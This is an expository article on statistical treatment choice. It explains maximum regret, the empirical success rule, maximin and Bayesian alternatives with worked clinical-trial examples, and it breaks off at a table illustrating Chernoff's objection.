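# Maximum regret in treatment choice, and when acting on sample estimates is justified

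## The problem of choosing a treatment from a sample

Treatment choice is the problem of deciding which of several treatments a population should receive when the evidence comes from a finite sample of people. Health services face it when they compare two drugs, and courts when they compare two kinds of sentence. Because a sample can mislead, any method of choosing from data may select a worse treatment. Statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald began to build in the late 1930s, compares these methods by how well people fare under them. One measure it uses is maximum regret. A method's regret in a given situation is the average welfare lost by using it instead of choosing the best treatment, and its maximum regret is the largest such loss across all the situations the decision maker thinks possible. Applied researchers mostly just estimate how well each treatment works,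 and someone then picks the treatment that would be best if the estimates were exact. Since about 2000, a small group of economists has been working out when this simpler approach works well.

Suppose twenty patients with the same illness join a trial of two treatments, a and b. The experimenter randomly assigns ten patients to each. A patient's outcome is 1 if they recover and 0 if they don't. Five patients recover on a and seven on b. A planner, the economists' term for someone who chooses on behalf of a group, must now decide how to treat everyone else with the illness, and has no information that distinguishes one of these people from another. More patients recovered on b, but if each treatment cured exactly half of all patients, b would still lead by two or more recoveries in about a quarter of trials this size.

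### States, samples and rules

Each person j has two potential outcomes, y_j(a) under treatment a and y_j(b) under treatment b. Nobody ever sees both, since a person receives only one treatment. This notation is valid only if a person's outcome depends on their own treatment and not on anyone else's, which is a harmless assumption for a painkiller but would be false for a vaccine. The planner wants as many recoveries as possible, so welfare is the mean outcome of the treated population. Because outcomes are 0 or 1, that mean is the probability of recovery.

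A state of nature, s, is one possible truth about how people respond to treatment, here a pair of recovery probabilities, p_a and p_b. The state space, S, is the set of all states that the planner thinks possible. A planner with no prior knowledge has to allow every pair of numbers between 0 and 1, which makes S a square. If a is the standard treatment and long experience has shown that 60 per cent of patients recover on it, S shrinks to a line segment, with only p_b unknown. The economist Charles Manski stresses in *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019) that the state space is ultimately subjective, though data may help to shape it. Let C be the set of available treatments and w(c, s) the welfare that treatment c yields in state s. Then w(a, s) = p_a and w(b, s) = p_b, and a planner who knew the true state would choose the treatment with the higher recovery probability.

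The sample, ψ, is the trial's result, here the pair of counts (5, 7). Each group can have from zero to ten recoveries, so the sample space, Ψ, contains 121 possible results. The sampling distribution, Q_s, gives the probability of each result when s is the truth. If the patients are a random draw from the population, all of them take their assigned treatment, and the experimenter records every outcome, then Q_s consists of two binomial distributions, ten draws with probability p_a and ten with p_b. A trial with unlimited patients would reveal both probabilities exactly, but ten patients per group rule out almost no values of p_a and p_b, since even a treatment that cures one patient in a hundred could, very rarely, cure seven of the ten who receive it.

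A statistical treatment rule, c(·), is a function that assigns a treatment to every possible sample, and c(ψ) is the treatment it assigns to the sample ψ. A rule is therefore a complete plan that the planner could write down before the first patient enrols. With 121 possible results and two treatments, there are 2^121 possible rules, which is more than 10^36. Many are silly, such as the rule that gives everyone treatment a whatever the trial shows, or those that give everyone the treatment that did worse.

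### Judging a rule before the data arrive

Wald's central idea was to judge the plan and not the single choice that comes out of it. In the terms of Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, the experimenter picks a decision function, and its merit depends entirely on how it performs, on average over the samples that could occur, under each distribution that might be the true one. Wald counted losses, and used the word "risk" for the expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations. Manski turns the sign round and speaks of expected welfare. For the two-treatment trial it is

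E_s{w[c(ψ), s]} = p_a · Q_s[c(ψ) = a] + p_b · Q_s[c(ψ) = b],

that is, the recovery rate of each treatment, weighted by the chance that the trial leads the planner to it.

One rule gives everyone the treatment with more recoveries in the trial and settles ties with a coin flip. If p_a = 0.4 and p_b = 0.6, a trial with ten patients per treatment leads this rule to choose b with probability 0.81, so expected welfare is 0.4 × 0.19 + 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.56. If p_a = 0.45 and p_b = 0.55, the probability of choosing b falls to 0.67 and expected welfare is about 0.52. The rule "always a" yields 0.4 and 0.45 in these two states. But if p_a = 0.6 and p_b = 0.4, "always a" yields 0.6, while the rule that follows the trial still yields about 0.56. Each rule therefore has a value of expected welfare for every point (p_a, p_b) in the square.

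This differs from what a researcher usually does with results. The researcher estimates the difference, here 0.7 minus 0.5, and its standard error, about 0.21. These figures describe one sample and the precision of one estimate. Whether b was the right choice depends on the unknown true state, so the planner can grade only the rule, which can be done for each possible state without any data. Wald (1942) illustrated the idea in his lectures *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* with two statisticians who test the same hypothesis on the same long run of samples using different procedures. He compared their records, first supposing that the hypothesis is true and then supposing that it is false.

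The Bayesian statistician James Berger argued in 1985 that a planner should condition on the observed data, and that from this point of view Wald's averaging over samples that might have been drawn looks "rather bizarre". Manski answers that someone has to choose a trial's size and design before any data exist, and can base that choice only on what the data might be. This answer is decisive for trial design but much less so for a planner who already has the results. If the planner is willing to put a probability distribution on the states, the two approaches lead to the same treatment under mild conditions. The rule with the highest average welfare, calculated before seeing the data, assigns for each sample the treatment that the planner would choose after updating the distribution on that sample.

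Some rules can be ruled out without any further principle. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. Wald's illustration uses nine measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ to decide whether θ is below zero. One rule uses the sign of the sample average, and another uses the sign of the sample median. The loss from a wrong decision is 1 when θ is farther from zero than some small margin, and 0 when it is closer. If θ is 0.5, outside the margin, the average leads to the wrong decision about 7 times in 100 and the median about 11 times. The median rule is inadmissible under this loss because the average does better at every θ beyond the margin and equally well within it.

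Requiring admissibility can rule out most treatment rules. In his lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski considers a planner who knows the success rate of the standard treatment and tests only the new one. A 1956 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin shows that the admissible rules are then the threshold rules, which keep the standard treatment if the number of successes is below some cut-off, switch to the new one if it is above, and divide the population in any proportion at the cut-off. With ten test subjects, there are 2,048 ways to assign one treatment or the other to the eleven possible results, and only twelve of them are threshold rules.

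Those twelve rules range from one that adopts the new treatment only after ten recoveries out of ten to one that adopts it even after none. "Always a" is admissible in the twenty-patient trial too, because any rule that ever leads to b does worse than "always a" in the states where a is better. Admissibility removes bad rules but does not identify a best one. To choose among the remaining rules, the planner needs a criterion that reduces each rule's profile to one number, such as average welfare under a prior distribution, welfare in the worst state (the maximin criterion), or maximum regret.

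### Acting as if the estimate were true

Most planners never set out to compare profiles. They use the sample to guess the state, and then do what would be best if the guess were right. Write s(ψ) for the guess, a function that takes each sample to a point in the state space. As-if optimisation means solving

max over c in C of w[c, s(ψ)]

for whatever sample turns up, with some extra rule to break ties. The data go into an estimate, the estimate goes into the welfare function in place of the truth, and out comes a treatment. Since this assigns a treatment to every possible sample, it is a statistical treatment rule like any other, and the planner can work out its expected welfare in the same way.

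The natural estimate of each recovery probability is the recovery rate in the trial, so s(ψ) = (0.5, 0.7). The econometrician Arthur Goldberger called this the analogy principle, which estimates an unknown population quantity with the statistic that has the same property in the sample. Using these rates in place of the true probabilities gives w(a, s(ψ)) = 0.5 and w(b, s(ψ)) = 0.7, so everyone receives b. This is the empirical success rule, which gives the population the treatment with the highest average outcome in the trial. It is the simplest case of as-if optimisation, and other estimates can lead to a different choice. Suppose the planner knows that a cures 68 per cent of patients. The raw rate for b, seven in ten, leads the planner to choose b. A more cautious estimator that adds one imaginary recovery and one imaginary failure gives eight in twelve, about 67 per cent, so the planner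 chooses a.

One attraction of the empirical success rule is that it is easy to compute, since it takes two averages and one comparison. To find the best rule under any of Wald's criteria, the planner has to average over samples for each rule and state, then take an average or an extreme over all the states, and then search through all the rules. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, describes these as three nested operations and doubts that a practical general way to perform them will appear soon.

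Choosing the treatment with the best average outcome in the sample, known as the empirical success rule, may be all that a planner can do. Wald imagined one person who sees the data and decides. In medicine and public policy, researchers usually see the data and publish estimates, and the people who decide read the publication. Manski points out that such planners can choose only among the rules that the published summaries allow. They can apply the empirical success rule if a report lists the average outcome in each group, but not if it says only that the difference was not statistically significant.

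None of this, including the method's ease of use, shows that it serves patients well. Nor does the consistency of the estimates, which is the defence researchers usually offer. Consistency means that the estimate s_N(ψ) converges to the true state as the number of subjects N grows without limit, but it guarantees nothing about a trial of twenty patients. For example, an estimator is consistent if it reports the sample rates for trials with at least a thousand patients but reports p_a = 1 and p_b = 0 for every smaller trial, whatever happened in it. A planner who acted on this estimator after the twenty-patient trial would give everyone treatment a regardless of the results.

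Manski distinguishes two forms of consistency. An as-if choice is pointwise consistent if, in each state, its expected loss relative to the best treatment shrinks to zero as N grows, and uniformly consistent if the largest such loss over the whole state space shrinks to zero. Under pointwise consistency, the sample size that is large enough may differ from state to state, and the planner does not know which state is true. Uniform consistency removes that problem but still describes only a limit, so it does not establish how well a rule performs at a given sample size. With ten patients per treatment, for example, the empirical success rule chooses the worse treatment about 19 per cent of the time when the true success rates are 0.4 and 0.6, and 33 per cent of the time when they are 0.45 and 0.55. Convergence to the truth also presupposes that the true state lies inside the researcher's fitted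 model, whereas the planner needs a rule that does well in every state that might be true. Defending as-if optimisation therefore requires calculating its expected welfare over the state space at the trial's actual sample size.

### From Wald to Manski

Doubts about estimating first and deciding afterwards are almost as old as statistical decision theory, which Wald first set out in a 1939 paper on estimation and testing. In lectures, Wald took the case of a manufacturer who must judge whether the quality of a product lies below, between or above two limits, and remarked that estimating the quality and seeing where it falls is "by no means the 'best' answer". The Norwegian econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, who knew Wald well in wartime America, wrote in 1944 that the "two-step" procedure of estimating a distribution and then deriving a prediction from it "may not be very efficient". Haavelmo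 recommended Wald's approach instead, but found that it would involve "heavy algebra" and ended by sketching as-if optimisation. Wald (1949) presented the general theory in the article *Statistical Decision Functions*, a year before the book of the same title. Leonard Savage, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), attacked Wald's worst-case criterion as too pessimistic, and Manski credits Savage with the proposal to minimise maximum regret. Econometricians meanwhile turned to estimation and testing, and by the 1970s work on Wald's programme had largely stopped outside its Bayesian branch. Manski attributes this to the difficulty of the mathematics and to fading interest in analysing data for the purpose of making decisions. In 2000 Manski returned to the subject with a paper on choosing treatments when the data cannot fully reveal how people respond. Manski (2004), in *Statistical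 Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, then applied Savage's criterion, known as minimax regret, to data from a randomised experiment. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, reports that clinical researchers still compare treatments mainly by hypothesis tests, and urges them to use Wald's theory instead.

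## Regret and how its maximum is computed

Savage's criterion compares rules by their maximum regret. In symbols, the regret of a rule in a state s is the welfare of the better treatment minus the expected welfare of the rule,

R(c, s) = max[w(a, s), w(b, s)] − E_s{w[c(ψ), s]},

and the rule's maximum regret is the largest value of R(c, s) over all the states in S.

With cure rates of 40 per cent for a and 60 per cent for b, a planner who follows the trial of ten patients per treatment achieves an average cure rate of 0.563. The best possible is 0.6, so regret is 0.037, or between three and four lost recoveries for every hundred people treated. "Always a" has a regret of 0.2 in this state. If the cure rates are swapped, "always a" has no regret, and following the trial still has a regret of 0.037.

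Regret has two other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. Psychologists use the word for an emotion, but a treatment rule has regret whether or not anyone feels sorry about the choice. Computer scientists who study sequential learning add up the losses from a series of choices made while evidence is still coming in, and call the total cumulative regret. Here the planner runs one trial and then chooses once. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) draws the same contrast. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, describes "maximum regret" as shorthand for a rule's maximum sub-optimality across the feasible states, a clumsier phrase that is harder to misread.

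### Error probability times loss

With two treatments, regret has a very simple form. Suppose b is the better treatment in state s, and let e_s be the probability that the sample leads the planner to a. The population then gets w(a, s) with probability e_s and w(b, s) with probability 1 − e_s, so expected welfare is

e_s · w(a, s) + (1 − e_s) · w(b, s) = w(b, s) − e_s · [w(b, s) − w(a, s)].

Subtracting this from w(b, s), the best possible welfare, leaves e_s · [w(b, s) − w(a, s)]. The same steps work when a is better, so in every state

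R(c, s) = e_s · |w(a, s) − w(b, s)|.

Regret is the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the welfare lost by doing so. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) presents this as a table of payoffs, in which the loss is zero for a correct decision and the size of the effect for a wrong one. The formula does not depend on which treatment is the established one, so wrongly adopting a new drug and wrongly rejecting it count equally if the two mistakes are equally likely and lose the same number of recoveries.

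As the gap between the treatments grows, a mistake does more harm but becomes less likely. In the trial with ten patients per treatment, suppose the cure rates lie on either side of one half. If they differ by only 0.01, the planner picks the worse treatment 48 per cent of the time but loses so little by it that regret is 0.005. If they differ by 0.6, the planner makes a mistake in about two of every thousand trials, and regret is 0.001. The maximum regret of the empirical success rule in this trial is 0.038, which occurs when the rates differ by about 0.17 and the planner is wrong between a fifth and a quarter of the time.

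In larger trials, the regret curve has the same hump, but its peak is lower and occurs at an effect closer to zero. Manski reports a calculation, made with the economist Aleksey Tetenov, for trials with 145 patients per treatment. The empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for a standard significance test, and both maxima occur at effects of intermediate size.

### One patient per treatment

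The smallest trial that compares two treatments has two patients, and computing its maximum regret takes a few lines of algebra. One patient receives treatment a and the other treatment b. If only one of them recovers, the planner gives everyone that patient's treatment. If both recover or neither does, the planner tosses a fair coin to choose the treatment.

Suppose b is better, and write δ for the effect, p_b − p_a. The planner can end up with a in two ways. The patient on a may recover while the patient on b does not, which has probability p_a(1 − p_b). Or the patients may tie, which has probability p_a·p_b + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_b), and the coin then comes down for a half the time. Adding these gives

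p_a(1 − p_b) + ½[p_a·p_b + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_b)] = ½(1 + p_a − p_b) = (1 − δ)/2.

The products cancel, so the probability of a mistake depends only on the difference between the cure rates and not on their level. Multiplying by the loss, δ, gives

regret = δ(1 − δ)/2.

This is a parabola that equals zero at δ = 0 and δ = 1 and peaks at δ = 1/2. There the planner chooses the worse treatment a quarter of the time and loses half a recovery per person when that happens, so maximum regret is 1/8. Any two cure rates that differ by one half produce it, such as 0 and 0.5 or 0.25 and 0.75.

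Whether a maximum regret of 1/8 is large depends on what the planner could achieve with no data. The rule "always a" has a regret of δ whenever b is better. In the worst state, a cures nobody and b cures everybody, so the rule's maximum regret is 1. A planner who chooses by coin toss is wrong half the time in every state, so regret is δ/2 and its maximum is 1/2.

| Effect δ (b better) | Chance of choosing a after the trial | Regret, following the trial | Regret, coin toss | Regret, "always a" |
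|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Choosing a treatment from two patients' outcomes therefore gives a maximum regret of 1/8, a quarter of that from a coin toss, and no other way of using those outcomes can lower it. Almost all of the improvement comes from large effects, and when the cure rates differ by 0.1, the trial is barely better than the coin toss.

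Settling ties with a fair coin can substantially reduce maximum regret. Suppose the planner instead settles every tie in favour of a, perhaps because a is the established treatment. If a cures nobody and b cures half of all patients, the trial ends in a tie half the time, and each tie gives everyone the useless treatment. Regret in that state is ½ × ½, or 1/4, double the maximum with the coin. The difference shrinks as trials grow, because ties become rarer. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, computed the maximum regret of a version of the empirical success rule that settles ties in favour of one treatment if more than half of the patients recovered and the other if fewer did. With five patients per treatment, it is 0.070, compared with 0.054 with a fair coin. With sixty per treatment, the figures are 0.0171 and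 0.0155.

### Estimates with a normal distribution

For larger trials the exact sums become long, but the difference between two averages is then close to normally distributed, and one short formula covers all such cases. Let θ be the true effect of b relative to a. Suppose the planner has an unbiased estimate of θ, meaning one that is right on average over samples, with a normal distribution and standard error σ. The planner chooses b if the estimate is positive and a if it is negative. When θ is positive, a mistake requires the estimate to fall at least θ/σ standard errors below its mean, which has probability Φ(−θ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. So

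regret = θ · Φ(−θ/σ).

Measuring the effect in standard errors, t = θ/σ, turns the formula into σ · tΦ(−t). The function tΦ(−t) is the same for every study, and σ only scales it. Its value is 0.10 at t = 0.25, 0.15 at t = 0.5, 0.17 at t = 0.75, 0.16 at t = 1, 0.10 at t = 1.5 and 0.05 at t = 2. At the peak the derivative is zero, so Φ(−t) = tφ(t), where φ is the normal density. The solution is t ≈ 0.75, where the planner errs about 23 per cent of the time. Maximum regret is therefore about 0.17σ. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2021) gives the same figure for an unbiased estimate. In its formula the multiplier of σ rises with the size of the possible bias, so 0.17 is the multiplier's lowest value.

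The approximation is close even in small trials. With N patients per treatment and outcomes of 0 or 1, the standard error is largest when both cure rates are near one half, where it is 1/√(2N). Maximum regret should then be about 0.17/√(2N), or 0.12/√N. With one patient per treatment, this formula gives 0.120, and the exact value is 0.125. With five, it gives 0.0538, and the exact value in Guggenberger and Huang's table is 0.0543. With a hundred, both are 0.0120. Because maximum regret is proportional to 1/√N, halving it requires four times as many patients.

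All of these maxima depend on the state space. The 0.17σ result holds only if S contains effects of at least three-quarters of a standard error, and Epanomeritakis and Viviano assume this, with a bound of 0.76. If the planner can rule out effects that large, regret keeps rising up to the edge of the state space, so it is highest at the largest effect allowed. In the two-patient trial, a planner who is sure that the cure rates differ by no more than 0.2 faces a maximum regret of 0.2 × 0.8/2, or 0.08.

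Recoveries coded as 0 or 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, but the variance of incomes or hospital costs has no such limit. Kawato and Sakaguchi show that if the planner can bound the effect but not the variance, maximum regret per person is half the largest possible effect, whatever the size of the trial, which is no better than tossing a coin. This is because outcomes in some states in S are so noisy that the trial leads to the worse treatment almost half the time, even when the effect is as large as it can be. Maximum regret depends on the size of the trial only if the planner also limits the variance.

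### Computing the maximum numerically

Most rules and most kinds of data have no formula like θΦ(−θ/σ), but a computer can approximate maximum regret for almost any rule that a researcher can program. *Evaluating the maximum regret of statistical treatment rules with sample data* (Litvin and Manski, 2021) presents a Stata command that does this. The user supplies a rule, a sample size and any restrictions on the state space. The command takes no data because maximum regret depends on the plan, not the results.

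1. Replace the state space with a finite grid of states. Litvin and Manski's default is ten evenly spaced values for each unknown probability.
2. Take one state from the grid, draw an artificial sample of the planned size from its sampling distribution, apply the rule to the sample, and record the treatment chosen.
3. Repeat the draw many times (the default is 1,000) and count how often the rule leads to the treatment that is worse in this state. This frequency estimates e_s.
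4. Multiply the frequency by the difference in welfare between the two treatments, which the grid state gives directly. The product is the estimated regret in that state.
5. Do the same for every other state on the grid, and report the largest regret along with the state that produced it.

The last item is useful because the worst state often shows why a rule fails. In simple cases, exact arithmetic can replace repeated draws. For the trial with ten patients per treatment, the computer can add up the probabilities of the 121 possible results.

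The grid is the weakest part of the procedure. The default grid's ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 are 0.11 apart, so the smallest nonzero effect on the grid is 0.11. For the trial with ten patients per treatment, the error is small, because the largest regret on the grid is about 0.035 and the true maximum is 0.038. With 250 patients per treatment, regret peaks at 0.0076, at an effect of about 0.034. At an effect of 0.11, regret is only 0.0007, so a user of the default grid would report less than a tenth of the true maximum. Litvin and Manski warn of this for randomised data and samples of more than about 500. A finer grid fixes this. Guggenberger and Huang used steps of 0.001 for each cure rate, and their preferred method matched the exact values to at least four decimal places. In a few cases the computed figure was very slightly below the exact one, which can happen when the search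 covers only some of the states.

Simulation also introduces error. When the true probability of a mistake is 23 per cent, the frequency in 1,000 simulated samples typically misses it by about one percentage point. The program then picks the largest of many regret estimates, which tends to be one that chance has pushed up. Using too few simulated samples therefore overstates maximum regret, while using too coarse a grid understates it. A user cannot tell which error is larger without running the program again with different settings.

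The third difficulty is the number of unknowns. A state has two unknowns in a randomised trial with two treatments, but five when people chose their own treatments, a case that Litvin and Manski's command also handles. Ten values for each of the five make 100,000 states and a hundred million simulated samples, which took less than five seconds for samples of fifty people. When the data include an instrumental variable, a third measurement that researchers use to correct for self-selection, a state has eleven unknowns and the grid can be a million times larger. One of Litvin and Manski's examples with an instrumental variable ran for almost five minutes, even with four of the unknowns fixed in advance.

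### Why the best rule is harder to find

Savage's criterion involves three nested operations, but evaluating a given rule requires only two: averaging over samples and maximizing over states. Finding the best rule also requires searching over every possible rule, which Manski considers the hardest of the three. Researchers studying treatment choice therefore often take simple rules that people already use and calculate how far from optimal they can be.

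The obstacle is the number of rules, which was already 2^121 with ten patients per treatment. For 300 patients per treatment, Guggenberger and Huang use a symmetry between recoveries and failures to greatly reduce the number, but 2^45,300 rules remain, too many for any computer to check one by one.

One method treats the problem as a game between the planner and an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks states to make regret large. In each round, nature finds the state in which the planner's current rule has the greatest regret and adds it to a weighted mixture of the states it has picked before. The planner then finds the best reply to that mixture and blends it into the current rule. Economists call this procedure fictitious play. The planner can find the best reply without searching through every possible rule, because nature's mixture is a probability distribution over states. Bayes'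 rule therefore gives the expected cure rate of each treatment after any sample, and the best reply is to choose the treatment with the higher rate for each sample. Each round also yields a lower and an upper limit on the smallest maximum regret that any rule can achieve on the grid, and the planner can stop when the two are close enough.

With 300 patients per treatment, 2,000 rounds took 51 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a rule with a maximum regret of 0.006939. The exact minimum, known from theory for trials with equal groups, is 0.006940. The method is most useful when the groups differ in size, because no general formula for the best rule exists in that case. It avoids searching over rules, but nature's step still searches the whole grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of treatments.

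## Why maximum regret rather than the worst outcome or a prior

The case for ranking treatment rules by maximum regret has three premises. The planner has no credible prior, meaning no probability distribution over the states that the planner could defend to others. A good rule should therefore do well whichever state is true. Doing well in a state means coming close to the best welfare possible in that state. Bayesians reject the first premise. Supporters of the maximin criterion, which ranks rules by their welfare in the worst state, can accept it but disagree about what doing well means.

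Suppose an illness has a mild and a severe form, and the planner does not know which one is spreading. Treatment a cures 6 per cent of severe cases and b cures 5 per cent. In mild cases, a cures 50 per cent and b cures 90 per cent. A planner who looks only at the worst outcome compares 6 with 5 per cent and gives everyone a. Compared with b, that choice gains one recovery per hundred patients if the illness is severe and loses forty if it is mild. The maximum regret of a is therefore 0.40 and that of b is 0.01, so a planner who minimises maximum regret gives everyone b. Severe illness lowers welfare under both treatments, and the planner can do almost nothing about it. Regret leaves out this loss because it compares each choice with the best one in the same state. Manski argues that regret therefore measures the welfare the planner loses by not knowing the truth.

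### Maximin and trial data

Maximin performs even worse when the planner has data. Let a be a standard treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients, as long experience has shown, and let b be an innovation whose cure rate, p_b, could be anything from 0 to 1. An experimenter gives b to N patients and counts the recoveries. For any rule, let q be the share of the population that receives b, averaged over the samples that p_b could produce. Expected welfare is then

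0.6 + (p_b − 0.6) · q.

The rule "never adopt b" has q = 0, so it yields 0.6 in every state. Any other rule gives b to at least some people after at least one possible result. If p_b is between 0 and 0.6, every count of recoveries from 0 to N has some chance of occurring, so q is above zero and expected welfare is below 0.6. Every such rule therefore has lower worst-case welfare than "never adopt b", and a maximin planner keeps the standard treatment whatever the trial shows. Manski gives this proof, which holds for any N, so the planner would still choose a even if a million patients took b and all of them recovered.

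With ten patients, the figures are as follows.

| Rule | Worst-case expected welfare | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt b | 0.6000 | 0.400 |
| Adopt b only if all ten recover | 0.5999 | 0.203 |
| Adopt b if seven or more recover, toss a coin at six | 0.572 | 0.028 |
| Always adopt b | 0 | 0.600 |

Adopting b only if all ten trial patients recover loses, at worst, about one recovery per 8,000 people compared with never adopting it. The maximin planner refuses this risk, and therefore gives up forty recoveries per hundred people if b cures everybody. Adopting b after seven or more recoveries, and tossing a coin at six, has a maximum regret of 0.028. The lowest any rule can achieve is about 0.027.

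If the planner knows nothing about either treatment, the state space includes the state in which both cure nobody. Every rule yields zero there, so maximin can't choose between them. If the planner is instead sure only that a cures at least 31 per cent of patients and b at least 30 per cent, "always a" never yields less than 0.31, while any rule that sometimes assigns b yields less than that when both rates are at their minimum. The maximin planner therefore gives everyone a, whatever the trial shows, because of a one-point difference between two lower bounds.

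Savage made this objection in 1951, calling maximin "ultrapessimistic" and saying it can lead to the absurd conclusion that "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as if in complete ignorance (quoted in Manski). Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that ignoring all data is also maximin-optimal in a large class of problems where even unlimited data would not show which treatment is better.

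Regret escapes this objection only in some problems, contrary to what Savage thought. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gives an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic and maximin is not. The article also shows that for any table of payoffs with at least three states, in regret form or not, there is some experiment for which the minimax rule is ultrapessimistic. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, found that when the planner cares about a quantile of outcomes instead of their mean, and already knows that this quantile exceeds one half for untreated people, the only minimax-regret rule is never to treat. So minimax regret's advantage over maximin has to be checked for each kind of problem. It holds for an ordinary randomised trial with mean outcomes, where minimising maximum regret leads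 the planner to use the data in much the same way as the empirical success rule.

### The case for a prior

A Bayesian planner puts a prior distribution, π, on the states and chooses the rule with the highest average welfare. That rule also has the lowest average regret, because the best attainable welfare in each state does not depend on the rule. Welfare and regret can lead to different choices only when the planner judges each rule by its worst state.

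The main attraction of the Bayesian approach is that the choice depends only on the data that actually arrived. With finitely many states and samples, and writing Q_s(ψ) for the probability of sample ψ in state s, the average welfare of a rule is

Σ_s π(s) Σ_ψ Q_s(ψ) · w[c(ψ), s] = Σ_ψ Σ_s π(s) Q_s(ψ) · w[c(ψ), s].

The right-hand side adds the same terms in a different order, so that the treatment for a given sample appears only in that sample's terms. The planner can therefore choose the best treatment for each sample separately. By Bayes' rule, the weights π(s)Q_s(ψ) are proportional to the posterior probabilities of the states given ψ. So a Bayesian who plans in advance chooses the same treatments as one who waits for the data, provided that the planner can use any rule and some technical conditions hold.

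Maximum regret cannot be split up in this way, because the planner sums over samples before taking the maximum over states. In the trial of ten patients, the number of people who should receive b after six recoveries depends on what the planner would have done after five or seven, since every possible result contributes to the chance of a mistake in the worst state. Berger's objection to averaging over unseen samples therefore still applies to a planner with a finished trial, although Manski notes that Berger accepts such averaging when designing a trial.

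Manski's stronger reply is that conditioning on the data requires a prior, and people disagree about priors. The earlier estimator that added one imaginary recovery and one imaginary failure is the Bayesian estimate for a planner who considers every value of p_b equally likely. If a is known to cure 60 per cent of patients and seven of ten patients recover on b, this planner estimates p_b at 8/12, or 67 per cent, and adopts b. A second planner, who has seen many promising drugs fail, has a prior equivalent to twenty imaginary patients, ten of whom recovered. This planner estimates p_b at 17/30, or 57 per cent, and keeps a. Both planners reason correctly from the same data but choose different treatments because their priors differ.

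The sceptical planner adopts b only after nine or more recoveries. The maximum regret of this rule is about 0.125, at a cure rate near 80 per cent, compared with 0.036 for the planner with the uniform prior. The sceptic can answer that a cure rate of 80 per cent is nearly three standard deviations above the average of the sceptical prior, so it makes little sense to guard against it. This is a good answer if the prior summarises the results of hundreds of similar drugs, because ignoring it would waste evidence. If the planner made the prior up, it gives no good reason to think that such a high cure rate is unlikely. Bayesians who lack a prior of their own often suggest a standard one, called a "reference" or "objective" prior, but Manski points out that they have not agreed on which one to use, and that the choice affects the decision.

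Savage, an early advocate of minimising maximum regret, later became a leading Bayesian. The 1954 edition of *Foundations of Statistics* derived subjective expected utility maximisation from axioms about choice. In a preface to a later edition, Savage (1972) admitted that the book had promised to justify the popular frequentist methods in terms of personal probability, but had failed to do so for one method after another. The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg had meanwhile questioned whether people follow Savage's axioms, and whether they should.

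### Changing one's mind after seeing the data

Although the minimax-regret rule uses no prior, it is the best rule for a planner who holds a particular prior, called the least favourable prior. This prior is nature's equilibrium mixture of states in the game between the planner and nature. In the two-patient trial, one such prior gives equal weight to the cure rates (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). The planner need not believe the prior, which depends on the size and design of the trial.

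Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use this fact to update Berger's objection. They ask whether a planner who adopted the minimax-regret rule in advance would still want to follow it after seeing the results. Their example, from the economist Jörg Stoye, is a trial of 1,100 patients in which a coin toss decides each patient's treatment. By chance, 1,000 patients receive treatment a and 100 receive treatment b. On a, 550 patients (55 per cent) recover, and on b, 99 patients (99 per cent) do. The difference in recovery rates is more than twenty standard errors from zero, yet the minimax-regret rule assigns everyone treatment a.

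Under the rule, each recovery on a and each failure on b counts as a point for a, which gives 550 + 1 = 551. Each recovery on b and each failure on a counts as a point for b, which gives 99 + 450 = 549. This weighs the evidence correctly if the two cure rates lie symmetrically around one half, as they do in the least favourable states that Stoye used. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this trial puts all its weight on states in which the cure rates differ by about 0.023. It would be unreasonable to still hold such a prior after a trial in which the observed rates differed by 0.44.

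Assigning patients by coin flip would almost never produce such a lopsided trial, since 100 patients on b is about 27 standard deviations below the expected 550. The failure therefore barely affects maximum regret, which averages over samples. But Lim and Park simulated trials of 1,000 patients and found that the minimax-regret rule and a conventional significance test disagree in a similar way with non-negligible probability when cure rates are close to 0 or 1.

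This is a serious objection to the minimax-regret rule, but a less serious one to using maximum regret to evaluate other rules. In a balanced trial, the minimax-regret rule and the empirical success rule both choose the treatment with more recoveries. In the trial with 1,100 patients, the empirical success rule chooses b, and its maximum regret, about 0.005 by the normal approximation, is practically the same as the lowest attainable. A planner who accepts any near-optimal rule can therefore use the empirical success rule. Lim and Park also show that as-if optimisation is a special case of the criteria they propose, under which a planner never has a reason to depart from the plan.

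### How an unchosen option can change the choice

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Suppose one of two strains is causing an illness. The planner has no data on which one and must give everyone the same treatment. The table shows recoveries per dozen patients under treatments x, y and z.

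| Treatment | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Maximum regret, x and y only | Maximum regret with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| y | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| z | 0 | 11 | – | 8 |

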